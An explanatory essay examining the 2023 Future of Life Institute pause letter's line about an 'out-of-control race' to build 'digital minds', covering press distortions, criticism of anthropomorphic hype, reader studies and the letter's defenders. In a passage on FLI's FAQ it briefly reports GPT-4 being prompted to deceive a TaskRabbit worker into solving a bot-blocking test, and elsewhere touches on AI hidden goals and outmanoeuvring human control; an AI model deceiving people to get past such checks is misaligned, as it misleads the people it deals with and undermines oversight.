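# The 2023 pause letter's line about an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds"

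## What the sentence says and how headlines used it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of about two pages, not counting signatures. FLI asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs could keep using GPT-4, a large language model (a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next) that the San Francisco company OpenAI had announced two weeks before the press took up the letter. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree to one quickly.

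Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they consulted the heads of several AI-focused NGOs and AI experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the Quebec institute Mila, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The other signatories, who made up most of the list, had no say in the letter's wording, including the line about "digital minds," and first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign.

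FLI dates the letter 22 March, but most reporters said it came out on Wednesday 29 March. People shared it on social media before FLI's embargo ended, and pranksters added names. CNN's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023) first listed Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman as signatories and then had to be corrected. TIME's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reported more than 1,000 names and warned that the magazine could not verify them all. FLI then tightened its checks. It counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total had passed 30,000 by September.

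### The sentence, claim by claim

The line that reporters often quoted is in the letter's first paragraph. FLI wrote that AI labs had spent recent months in "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds ...".

The line about an "out-of-control race" is the second half of a sentence. In the main clause, which most people who know the line have never seen, FLI complains that nobody is planning for advanced AI with the care it deserves. That standard of care comes from the Asilomar AI Principles, a list produced by a 2017 conference. The sentence mentions the race after the words "even though", as the circumstance that makes the lack of planning worse.

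The half that became famous contains four claims:

- AI labs are racing one another to build and release more powerful systems.
- That race is out of control.
- The things the labs are building are digital minds.
- Nobody, including the builders, can understand these things, predict them or reliably control them.

The claim that the race is out of control is largely separate from the claim that the systems are minds. Someone who thinks GPT-4 is nothing like a mind can still believe that competition is pushing companies to release it too fast. Someone else might accept the word "mind" but see only ordinary commercial rivalry where FLI saw an out-of-control race.

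"Out-of-control" modifies "race", so FLI was describing how companies behave towards each other. Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, explained the idea more clearly six months later, when he told The Guardian (2023) that many executives had privately wanted a pause but that "no company can pause alone". Such a race can be out of control even if every machine does exactly what its makers want.

The line mentions control of the machines only at the end, where FLI added "reliably". A system can be under control most of the time and still not be reliably controlled, so the wording covers a chatbot that usually follows its developer's rules but sometimes breaks them under an odd prompt. FLI didn't qualify "understand" and "predict" in the same way. Read strictly, they are the easiest words in the line to refute, since a single successful prediction of what a model will do would disprove the claim that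 no one can predict it. FLI presumably meant, though it didn't write, that nobody understands or predicts these systems well enough to be confident about their effects.

The word "control" appears once more in the letter's body, in the next paragraph, where FLI asks whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The three uses refer to different things: a race, a set of products, and civilization. Much of the confusion in the coverage comes from conflating them.

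FLI cited nothing for the line. The first of the letter's five footnotes lists twelve books and papers in support of the opening statement that AI poses profound risks. The second supports the remark that leading labs acknowledge those risks, and the third supports the claim that current systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The last two concern legal precedent and other technologies that societies have halted. The claims about the race, the digital minds and the inability to understand them come between the second and third footnotes. Some of the twelve works may well bear on these claims, but a reader would have to guess which.

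### Two uses of the word "minds"

"Minds" appears twice in the letter. FLI writes of "digital minds" in the first paragraph, and in the second asks whether we should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Elsewhere FLI mostly writes "systems" or "models", with one mention of "machines", and it uses "AI systems" in the request itself.

The phrases "digital minds" and "nonhuman minds" don't fit together perfectly. Labs can only deploy what exists, so the "digital minds" must include products already on the market in early 2023, whereas humanity has yet to decide whether to develop the "nonhuman minds." The passages are consistent if "nonhuman minds" means only future minds that could replace us, but FLI doesn't say this.

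A few paragraphs later, FLI describes the race again, saying labs should step back from a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". "Ever more powerful" has become "ever-larger", and the minds have become models. "Black-box" conveys that no one can understand the systems, since people can see what goes in and what comes out but not why. "Unpredictable" and "emergent capabilities" both convey that no one can predict them; emergent capabilities are abilities that appear as a model grows without anyone having designed them in. Only the point about reliable control is missing. FLI was therefore able to make most of its case in the ordinary vocabulary of machine learning.

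What "digital mind" adds depends on its meaning, and FLI did not define the phrase in the letter or the FAQ. It could mean at least three things: any capable information-processing system that runs on a computer; a conscious being, one for which there is something it is like to exist; or something that thinks the way a human does, with beliefs and intentions organised roughly as ours are.

The phrase "digital minds" appeared in philosophy before the letter. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used it for machines with "conscious experiences, desires, and capacity for reasoning and autonomous decision-making", and asked what people would owe to such beings. A digital mind might be copied by the million, need very little to live and enjoy life far more intensely than any human, so its claims on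 shared resources could be enormous. Their argument relies heavily on consciousness, though they noted that some accounts of moral status don't require it. They thought recent progress in machine learning had made it possible that digital minds would arrive in the foreseeable future, and added in parentheses that some might already exist "to a very limited extent".

Bostrom and Shulman used the term more loosely in a companion piece, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They wrote of digital minds "of various kinds and sophistication", some of which might be sentient, so a system could be a digital mind without feeling anything. They also held that AIs built quite differently from brains could be conscious, and that what is good for an AI may be very different from what is good for a person. An AI could therefore be conscious without being like a human. They thought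 it "not obvious" whether any AI systems of the time were conscious to some degree.

FLI's first footnote lists Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but neither of these papers, so the phrase may or may not have come from them. Bostrom and Shulman worried largely about harm to digital minds, though they also discuss security, while FLI worried about the harm such systems could cause. The letter doesn't mention consciousness or feeling. Its arguments require only the modest sense of "digital minds", capable information-processing systems, because people can fail to understand, predict or reliably control a system that has no inner life. But most readers associate "mind" with experience and human thought, and critics soon accused FLI of hype for choosing the word.

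### What the press did with it

Reporters who quoted the line at length nearly always copied it correctly. Perrigo and Kelly both printed it whole, with the complaint about planning in front. Some of the letter's other wording changed in the first hours. An archived copy of Wired's report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, still quotes a reference to GPT-5 that is missing from FLI's own copy, and an editor's note mentions an error in an earlier draft of the letter. The line itself seems not to have been revised, since its wording in Perrigo's story, time-stamped in the early hours of 29 March, matches the copy FLI produced in May.

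Several outlets started the quotation at "recent months" and left out the clause about planning. The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.* (2023) started at "locked in" and quoted the rest of the sentence. Its headline used a different phrase from the letter, about "profound risks to society". These cuts are ordinary newspaper practice and misquote nobody, but they turn the race, a supporting point in FLI's sentence, into the main one.

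The most prominent use of "digital minds" was in London, in the headline of the Guardian's *Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI* (2023), which ended with "giant AI 'digital minds'". Both parts of that phrase come from FLI, but FLI never combined them. "Giant" comes from the letter's title, where it describes experiments. The combined phrase suggests enormous artificial intellects that someone is about to create, whereas FLI had written about products that labs were already deploying. About four hours later, the paper rewrote the line beneath the headline but left the headline unchanged. Further down, the article quoted the letter from "Recent months" onwards.

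American broadcasters' headlines emphasized the race. Kelly's headline for CNN used the phrase "'out of control' AI race", and NPR's was similar, as in Alabama Public Radio's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* (2023). Both applied "out of control" to the race, and neither mentioned minds. The full NPR story, in GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), quotes the line near the top and later describes ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as "simply a text generator" that predicts which words would answer a prompt. The short article therefore contains two descriptions of the same technology, as a digital mind and as a text generator, and does not reconcile them. It also says the letter raises the spectre of "nefarious" AI, although FLI's line attributes no intentions, good or bad, to the machines.

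The Philadelphia Inquirer ran much the same text under another headline. Its *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt* (2023) referred to "the AI race sparked by ChatGPT", without mentioning control. The Week's *Do we need to pause the 'out-of-control' AI arms race* kept "out-of-control" and added "arms", a word FLI hadn't used but Kelly and Perrigo both had in their own prose.

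Other outlets kept the race but replaced "digital minds" with another term. The Verge, as excerpted at length on the blog Joe.My.God. (2023), described labs racing to develop and deploy "machine learning systems" and resumed quoting the letter just after those words, for the part about what no one can understand. The Institution of Engineering and Technology published almost identical wording in *Experts call for a pause on out of control AI race*. Wired's subheading used "ever-more-powerful AI systems". All three substitutions are outside the quotation marks around FLI's words, so the quoting is honest. They keep the claims about competition and ignorance but omit the claim that the products are minds.

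(Wired's headline has a separate problem. FLI did not ask for a pause on ChatGPT, and its FAQ says outright that systems already on the market could stay in use.)

Headlines distorted the sentence mainly by applying "out of control" to something other than the race. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* applied it to development, which is a loose but fair paraphrase, since the race is to develop AI. The Independent's *Elon Musk joins experts warning 'out of control' AI advances* applied it to advances, and the accompanying video was labelled a "chilling AI 'Terminator' warning", after the films in which machines make war on humanity. Cult of Mac's *Wozniak, Musk and leading researchers urge pause on 'out of control' AI* went furthest by applying it to AI itself. The phrase then means that the machines have already escaped their makers, whereas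 FLI said that companies could not stop competing and that control over their products was unreliable. Cult of Mac also used a picture from *Terminator*, with a caption saying that the letter doesn't refer to a rise of the machines "but it could have". All three articles quote FLI's words lower down, so anyone who read on could have noticed the change.

Shortening also distorted the end of the line. Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) reprinted the letter in full below a list of key points. According to the first point, labs are racing to build "powerful digital minds that no one can control", putting humanity's hold on its own civilization at risk. The summary omits "understand", "predict" and "reliably", which leaves an absolute claim that FLI didn't make. It also takes a question about civilization from the letter's next paragraph and presents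 it as a consequence of the race.

Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, a newsletter column broadly sympathetic to the pause, makes a smaller slip. It quotes the line correctly in an excerpt from the Times, then misquotes it as "an out-of-control race" to build "ever more digital minds". Omitting "powerful" changes FLI's worry about how capable the minds will be into one about how many there will be.

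Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) omits the "out-of-control race" line from its list of the letter's most important passages. The list includes the question about "nonhuman minds", and the article also quotes the letter's later description of the race, which mentions black-box models.

Later coverage shortened the line. In May 2023 a different non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Reporting on it for the Times, Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, quoted the March letter only as far as "digital minds". The Times's own March report had also included what the letter said was wrong with them. The Guardian's interview with Tegmark that September kept the ending but dropped the word "digital", leaving a race to develop "minds".

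## The case that the sentence is anthropomorphising hype

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, responded to the sentence in a Twitter thread in March 2023. She agreed that AI labs were in an out-of-control race, but said that nobody had built a "digital mind" or was in the process of building one.

She also disputed what FLI wrote about control and understanding. She argued that developers could control systems like ChatGPT by not releasing them the way they had, and that the labs themselves were hindering understanding by keeping their training data and designs secret.

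Bender's denial is wrong if "digital mind" is meant in the modest sense, because GPT-4 was certainly a capable information-processing system. It is a reasonable objection if the phrase is meant in either of the two stronger senses.

Her point about control only partly answers FLI. A company can control a chatbot's effect on the public by not releasing it, but it still may not know what the chatbot will output, and FLI's "reliably control" covers that too. Her point about the word "deploy" is stronger, because a reader who learns that not even the creators can control a product may forget that they chose to release it.

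Bender has since grown more suspicious of the idea that language models are mysterious. Her Oxford encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it "quite suspect" when promoters describe the source of the models' abilities as murky. She argues that claims about these abilities extrapolate from scores on finite sets of test questions. If what testers call reasoning is only the repeated output of likely next words, there may be no hidden reasoning to explain.

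### The paper in FLI's first footnote

Bender had a personal stake in FLI's letter because the first work cited in its first footnote is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, on their account, it strings likely words together without access to their meaning.

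FLI cited the paper to support its opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks, but the paper describes different risks. Bender (2024) lists among them environmental damage, research too expensive for most people to take part in, undocumented training data full of dominant groups' views, and generated text that reproduces systems of oppression. Bender (2025) adds in a slide that such text can mislead people. These harms don't require an intelligent machine, since a mediocre text generator could cause them if enough people used it.

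The paper does contain one strongly worded warning, which the software developer Simon Willison has quoted on his blog, that applications built to "believably mimic humans" bring "risk of extreme harms". So FLI was right that the four authors saw serious dangers. But this danger comes from software that imitates people, and calling the software a mind makes the imitation more convincing.

The four replied together on 31 March 2023. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and steered attention to the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds" with "human-competitive intelligence". (The two quoted phrases come from different sentences of the letter.)

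They also suggested that the phrase came from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted the same day, they called FLI a longtermist organisation and associated it with a future in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create "trillions of digital people". On this reading, FLI had slipped an ideological term into a description of commercial software. That's a plausible guess about the vocabulary, given how Bostrom and Shulman had used "digital minds", but FLI's argument in the letter doesn't rely on any such future.

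Mitchell, who oversaw ethical AI research at Google before moving to the AI company Hugging Face, also objected to the letter's priorities. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes her saying that FLI treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that ignoring current harms was a privilege some people don't have.

### From fluent text to misplaced blame

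The statement's central charge is that language like FLI's "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being behind the synthetic media". The four authors say this leads people to trust the output of systems like ChatGPT uncritically and to assign agency to the software when accountability belongs to its builders.

Bender's explanation of the first step comes from linguistics. She argues that readers understand a text by working out what someone must have been trying to convey with those words, using whatever they know about the author's beliefs and audience. Most of us suppose instead that the words themselves contain the meaning. On Bender's account, readers have to imagine a mind behind a text to make sense of it. She told Congress that before ChatGPT, it was safe to assume that coherent text came from a person with something to communicate. Readers still assume this, though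 there may now be no such person.

People tend to attribute understanding or thought to a computer that produces fluent language. This is called the ELIZA effect, after a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules. Some swapped pronouns and added a stock phrase, so "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Others responded to keywords, so "everybody" could produce "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum had it play a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions, because such a therapist needs to know almost nothing about the world. He expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and professional psychologists talked excitedly about widening access to therapy.

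Recent evidence suggests that the effect is common. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,100 people in ten countries talked for about four minutes with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. The participants knew it was a chatbot, and it was instructed not to pretend to be human. Even so, 75% rated it as at least somewhat conscious. I'd be wary of relying on that figure, since fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they explained in their own words what had seemed human or not. They talked about the flow of the conversation and the speed of the replies.

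Neither example involves hype, though. ELIZA's output alone was enough for Weizenbaum's secretary to confide in it, so a phrase like "digital minds" can at most strengthen an inference that users already make.

Two of the statement's authors, Gebru and Mitchell (2022), had already argued in *We Warned Google people might believe AI was sentient. Now it's happening* that calling a product sentient makes any wrongdoing look like the work of an independent being, even though a company made up of real people built the product. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, as summarised by DAIR, the research institute where Gebru works, similarly attributes harm in general to "the acts of people and corporations".

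This part of the charge fits FLI's sentence less well than the rest, because FLI described the labs as the ones racing, developing and deploying, and then asked them to pause. A company could still use the words "not even their creators" as an excuse.

### Does the wording change what readers think?

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), which Bender co-wrote, tests whether human-like descriptions raise trust. The team recruited 954 people for two studies and showed them eight pairs of invented products, such as two legal tools or two drone systems. Each product had two short pitches, one in human terms and one without them. In the plain versions, "artificial intelligence" might become "automatic pattern matching", and "neural networks" became "weighted networks". In each pair, participants saw one product pitched in human terms and the other in plain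 terms. They then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give its users better output.

The wording made almost no difference overall. People chose the human-like pitch for their own use 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times. On quality of output, they chose the human-like pitch 2,529 times and the plain one 2,439 times. Both results are about 51 to 49, and neither differs significantly from an even split.

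The exception was wording that presents a machine as something that knows, believes or decides, which is the kind closest to "digital mind". In the first study it received 56.5% of the choices about personal use, but the product seems to have mattered more than the wording. That study had used the wording only for recommendation systems and personal assistants. When the team used it for tutoring and shopping products in the second study, its share fell to 49.8%, while recommendation systems and personal assistants kept an advantage under a different human-like wording.

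Participants had to pick one product from each pair, so the data can't distinguish someone who trusted both far too much from someone who trusted neither. Many explained that they had picked the lesser of two evils. Plain wording also misled a few people, who preferred the plainly described product because they thought it wasn't AI.

A newer experiment used wording closer to FLI's sentence. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 Americans, most of whom read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written in human-like or plain language. One human-like passage said that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Both versions share FLI's claim that people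 don't understand the technology, but only the human-like one describes it as thinking.

Hou and colleagues measured opinions before and after the reading. With both technologies pooled, the data favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the data favoured no difference on seven measures, weakly favoured an effect on one, and were inconclusive on five. Those five included whether humans might lose control of AI and how much responsibility the AI itself bears for harm, which are probably the two measures that matter most to the critics.

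Another 97 participants did change their opinions after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. They also described a chatbot in more human terms, though the statistical support for that is modest. Their view of developers' responsibility didn't noticeably change, which counts against the idea that alarming texts make readers hold developers less responsible, at least after one sitting.

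*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) looked at blame more directly. The researchers gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then described driving-assistance systems in matching terms. The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI or held it accountable, but the "trustworthy" group saw the technology as more benevolent and easier to use.

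*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental support for the critics. Participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Among 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, than the other groups did. A second study of 604 people replicated this and found that the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. So a description can change how much mind people see in a model, and a mechanical one may make them more careful. However, a video arguing that chatbots are companions is a much stronger intervention than two words in a letter.

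Seeing a model as human-like also doesn't reliably lead people to trust it. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied how human a chatbot's manner was. Overall, users saw the more human version as more humanlike, but a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another.

These results weaken the claim that a phrase like "digital minds" makes readers trust chatbots too much. They don't address the complaint that the phrase is inaccurate, which doesn't depend on whether it changes readers' opinions. They also can't show what years of such language might do, or whether it changes what journalists cover and legislators work on. Bender, Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors were worried about that too, and an online survey of individual readers isn't designed to detect it.

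Bender and her co-author Nanna Inie have not softened their position. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they write that human-like language "promotes misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization", without discussing their own null result. They borrow an argument about "wishful mnemonics" that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976. McDermott argued that a programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and that he should call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands.

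They recommend describing what people use a system to do, and saying what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". "Digital minds" clearly fails McDermott's test. FLI's later term "black-box models" does much better.

### Hype about danger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had a separate objection, that FLI had picked the wrong dangers. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, addresses the questions in the letter's second paragraph more than the "digital minds" sentence. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work, and safety were among the main risks of AI, but said that in each case FLI had chosen a speculative version and ignored one that was already hurting people.

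FLI asked about machines flooding the world with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that distributing disinformation is harder than writing it, and that careless reliance on AI was the bigger problem. For example, the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. FLI asked about automating away all jobs, and they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment and to workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for under $2 an hour. FLI asked about "nonhuman minds", and they pointed to security flaws in existing chatbots, such as leaking confidential details, which would become more dangerous once people connected the chatbots to real-world tools.

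They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises. Their example was FLI's reliance on OpenAI's own paper for the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", even though scores on exams designed for humans are weak evidence of real-world usefulness. That judgement was about the models of March 2023 and doesn't automatically apply to later ones.

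Narayanan and Kapoor also disagreed with Bender about control, though neither side emphasised the disagreement. They thought containment was hopeless because a compressed language model in GPT-3's class could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. If so, a developer can contain a system by withholding it only until someone else builds or distributes something similar.

Some critics go further and argue that frightening claims work as advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses GPT-4's system card, a document OpenAI published voluntarily about the model's training and failures. The card includes an alarming story about the model's behaviour but omits the human prompts and interventions behind it. The article suggests that a company might want its product to sound scary because such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy".

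This account of motive fits OpenAI better than FLI, which had no model to sell, asked the labs to stop and rejected the charge of hype. Narayanan and Kapoor's version doesn't need a motive. They argued that the warning, whoever writes it, portrays companies as "creators of otherworldly tools" and gives them a reason to restrict access to their models. There is little evidence, though, that fear sells AI. Participants in Hou and colleagues' survey liked AI less after reading about catastrophe, although investors and corporate buyers may react differently.

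Bender was still making the argument in 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She argued that talk of destroying humanity draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited labour. "Unsubstantiated" was a fairer description of claims about GPT-4 than of claims about the far more capable models of 2026. Her complaint about distraction doesn't depend on the models being weak, since a powerful system can also use a great deal of electricity and rely on badly paid workers.

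## The case for the sentence, and what signatories meant by signing

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the charge of hype in its FAQ of 31 March 2023, published the same day as the Stochastic Parrots authors' statement. FLI wrote that AI systems were becoming quite general and could already compete with people at a very wide range of tasks. It added that many leading AI scientists thought labs could go on to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at almost any task, and that many labs said this was their goal. FLI knew of no natural law that would stop them, so it assumed that AGI was possible and might come sooner than many people expected. It admitted that it could be wrong, but said that the implications for society were profound if it was right. The argument therefore requires only that the chance of AGI be serious enough to prepare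 for, even if AGI is neither certain nor close.

For readers who thought AGI was hype, FLI gave three examples of danger that didn't depend on AGI. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing drugs could design biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented that people could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, into solving a test meant to keep bots out. And a news report had described a suicide that followed a "conversation" with a GPT clone. FLI itself put "conversation" in quotation marks, and so was more cautious with that word than it had been with "minds".

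FLI also denied ignoring present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the environment, and the concentration of economic power, and said it had supported several efforts to deal with them. One was the US Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI, so FLI had publicly opposed at least one kind of hype.

In all of this, FLI was defending a forecast and a set of priorities. But the critics had also complained that FLI was describing existing software as something it was not, and a forecast about future systems can't answer that complaint. FLI's answers never use the word "minds". FLI came closest to discussing its vocabulary when it wrote "Regardless how we name it" and then repeated that AI systems were growing more powerful. It said it would keep updating the FAQ, but more than three years later the FAQ still has no entry on "minds".

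Neither Max Tegmark nor Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded FLI with him and now runs it, appears to have defended the phrase in public. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that he had never expected an immediate pause. Asked whether the human brain works the same way as a large language model, he said no, so he is unlikely to have thought of GPT-4 as a mind organised like ours. Aguirre told Filan (2025) that companies were developing AGI in a "rather unsafe race dynamic" and that FLI still wanted a pause, and he too spoke of "systems".

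Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the letter, came closer to addressing the subject but did not defend the word. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that he asked the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals and was using them to choose its outputs. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." His answer is good support for FLI's claim that nobody understands these systems. It is also a reason not to be too confident that GPT-4 had nothing mind-like inside it, but it is far from enough to justify calling GPT-4 a mind.

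### Competence without consciousness

A better defence was available in earlier writing by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, its explainer for the general public, treats consciousness as irrelevant to AI risk. As FLI put it in 2022, in a line that Struckman and Kupiec quote, the risk comes "not from how it feels, but what it does". If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference whether the car has experiences. Machines can also have goals in a narrow sense. The easiest way to explain what a heat-seeking missile does is to say that its goal is to hit the target, and the missile is dangerous even though it has no sense of purpose. Machines could also do harm without malice, just as people who flood an anthill to build a dam don't hate ants.

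This supports the modest reading of "digital minds" and so helps defend the sentence as true, but it is a much weaker defence of the word "minds". The missile has goals in FLI's narrow sense, yet nobody calls a missile a mind. If feelings are irrelevant, "minds" is an odd choice, because it makes most readers think of them. FLI knew the risk, because in the same explainer it complains about headlines that imply machines will rise up after becoming conscious or evil, and about journalists who illustrate AI stories with red-eyed metal monsters. Some editors did invoke *Terminator* in March 2023, and a sentence about "models" would have encouraged them less.

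"Mind" does convey something that "system" and "model" don't, since those words also cover payroll software and weather forecasting. FLI was worried about machines that could work around the people trying to restrain them, and English has few everyday words for such machines. Aguirre had the same difficulty when he explained superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) to Filan. He imagined ten kindergartners who bring in a corporate chief executive to solve their problems. The children couldn't control the executive, who would be more knowledgeable, persuasive and wily than all of them. Like "mind", the comparison uses human terms to convey what being outmanoeuvred would be like.

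But this justification, FLI's best for the word "minds", better suits the less famous passage in the letter's second paragraph, about "nonhuman minds" that might one day outsmart us. It suits the "digital minds" that labs were already deploying far less well. Days after the letter came out, Russell described GPT-4 as limited in its ability to form and carry out complex plans, though he thought future releases might not be so limited.

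FLI later made the same point without the term "digital minds". Its web page about artificial intelligence repeats the letter's phrase "not even their creators" but applies it to "AI systems". FLI says we have no good way of knowing how these systems will act because nobody understands how they work. It adds that expert fears of extinction have nothing to do with "sentient machines".

### Why no company can pause alone

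Tegmark has defended the other half of the sentence, about the out-of-control race, at much greater length. He told The Guardian that no company could pause alone and that executives were trapped in a "race to the bottom".

Suppose two labs would both rather pause together than race. If one pauses while the other keeps training, the cautious lab loses customers, staff and investors, and the world is hardly any safer. Unless each is confident that the other will stop, both carry on. FLI used this reasoning in its FAQ, where it said that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve the pressure on each.

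A promise is enough only if the labs prefer a joint pause. A lab that would rather race while its rivals pause has an incentive to promise and then cheat. Preventing that requires inspection and penalties, which is presumably why FLI asked for a verifiable pause and for a government moratorium if the companies wouldn't agree.

Tegmark has described the companies in both ways. He told The Guardian about executives who wanted to stop, but to Albergotti he described executives driving at full speed towards a cliff in thick fog because there is a lot of money just over the edge. Many of them, he said, believe that whoever gets there first will gain enough power to stop everyone behind. Someone who believes that would see a pause as handing the decisive advantage to a rival, even if they say in private that they want to pause.

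Either way, no single company can end the race. Struckman and Kupiec report that on Lex Fridman's podcast in April 2023, he called this kind of pressure Moloch, after the monster that stands for destructive social forces in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

Tegmark's evidence about what executives privately want is thin. He didn't name them, he was campaigning for a pause, and an executive talking to a campaigner has an obvious motive for saying that competitors leave him no choice. Calling companies trapped is also in some tension with holding them responsible for what they release, which was Bender's concern. But Tegmark still wanted companies to be liable for the harm their systems cause, and he wanted a regulator that could hold back AI products until their makers had shown them to be safe, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

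### Bengio's narrower defence

Yoshua Bengio, whom FLI had also consulted, defended the letter on grounds that have little to do with minds. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a set of questions and answers on his website, he asked himself whether the letter's tone was too alarmist. He replied that the letter does not claim GPT-4 will become autonomous and threaten humanity, "which would be technically wrong". He thought it both dangerous and likely that people with bad intentions, or people who didn't understand the consequences, would misuse such tools and their successors.

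Bengio is right about the text, and he was just as careful in 2023 when David Remnick of The New Yorker asked him about a sentient AI that rewrites its own code and breaks free. He first checked whether Remnick meant current systems or future ones, then agreed that it was unlikely with current systems but thought there was a real risk later on.

Bengio said he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier. He changed his mind because AI had progressed unexpectedly fast and because companies had changed their behaviour after ChatGPT, when the less cautious ones gained a competitive advantage. He worried that they would abandon the habits of openness AI researchers had built up over the previous decade. He also distanced himself from much of what longtermists had written, and said that harm to people alive today was more tangible than distant risks and should not be put aside.

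Bengio's main short-term fear was political manipulation. Chatbots had become fluent enough to trick people into thinking they were talking to a peer, and somebody could use that to spread disinformation. Bender and her co-authors feared much the same thing, so their objection to calling software a mind applies here too. Bengio, who was one of the letter's best-known supporters and had advised on it, was able to make the case for signing without relying on the phrase "digital minds".

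### What early signatories thought they were signing

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec tried to find out what the letter's less famous signatories believed. They wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2023. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, about a quarter of those contacted. Struckman and Kupiec spoke to 21 of them and got written answers from the rest. The contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

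Hardly anyone signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause, and several signatories thought a pause was the wrong step. Struckman and Kupiec found that people had mostly signed to influence developers, governments or the public. Some wanted to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others, such as the roboticist Alan Winfield, were aiming at governments. Winfield said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Many wanted the public to pay attention, and expected the famous names on the list to help.

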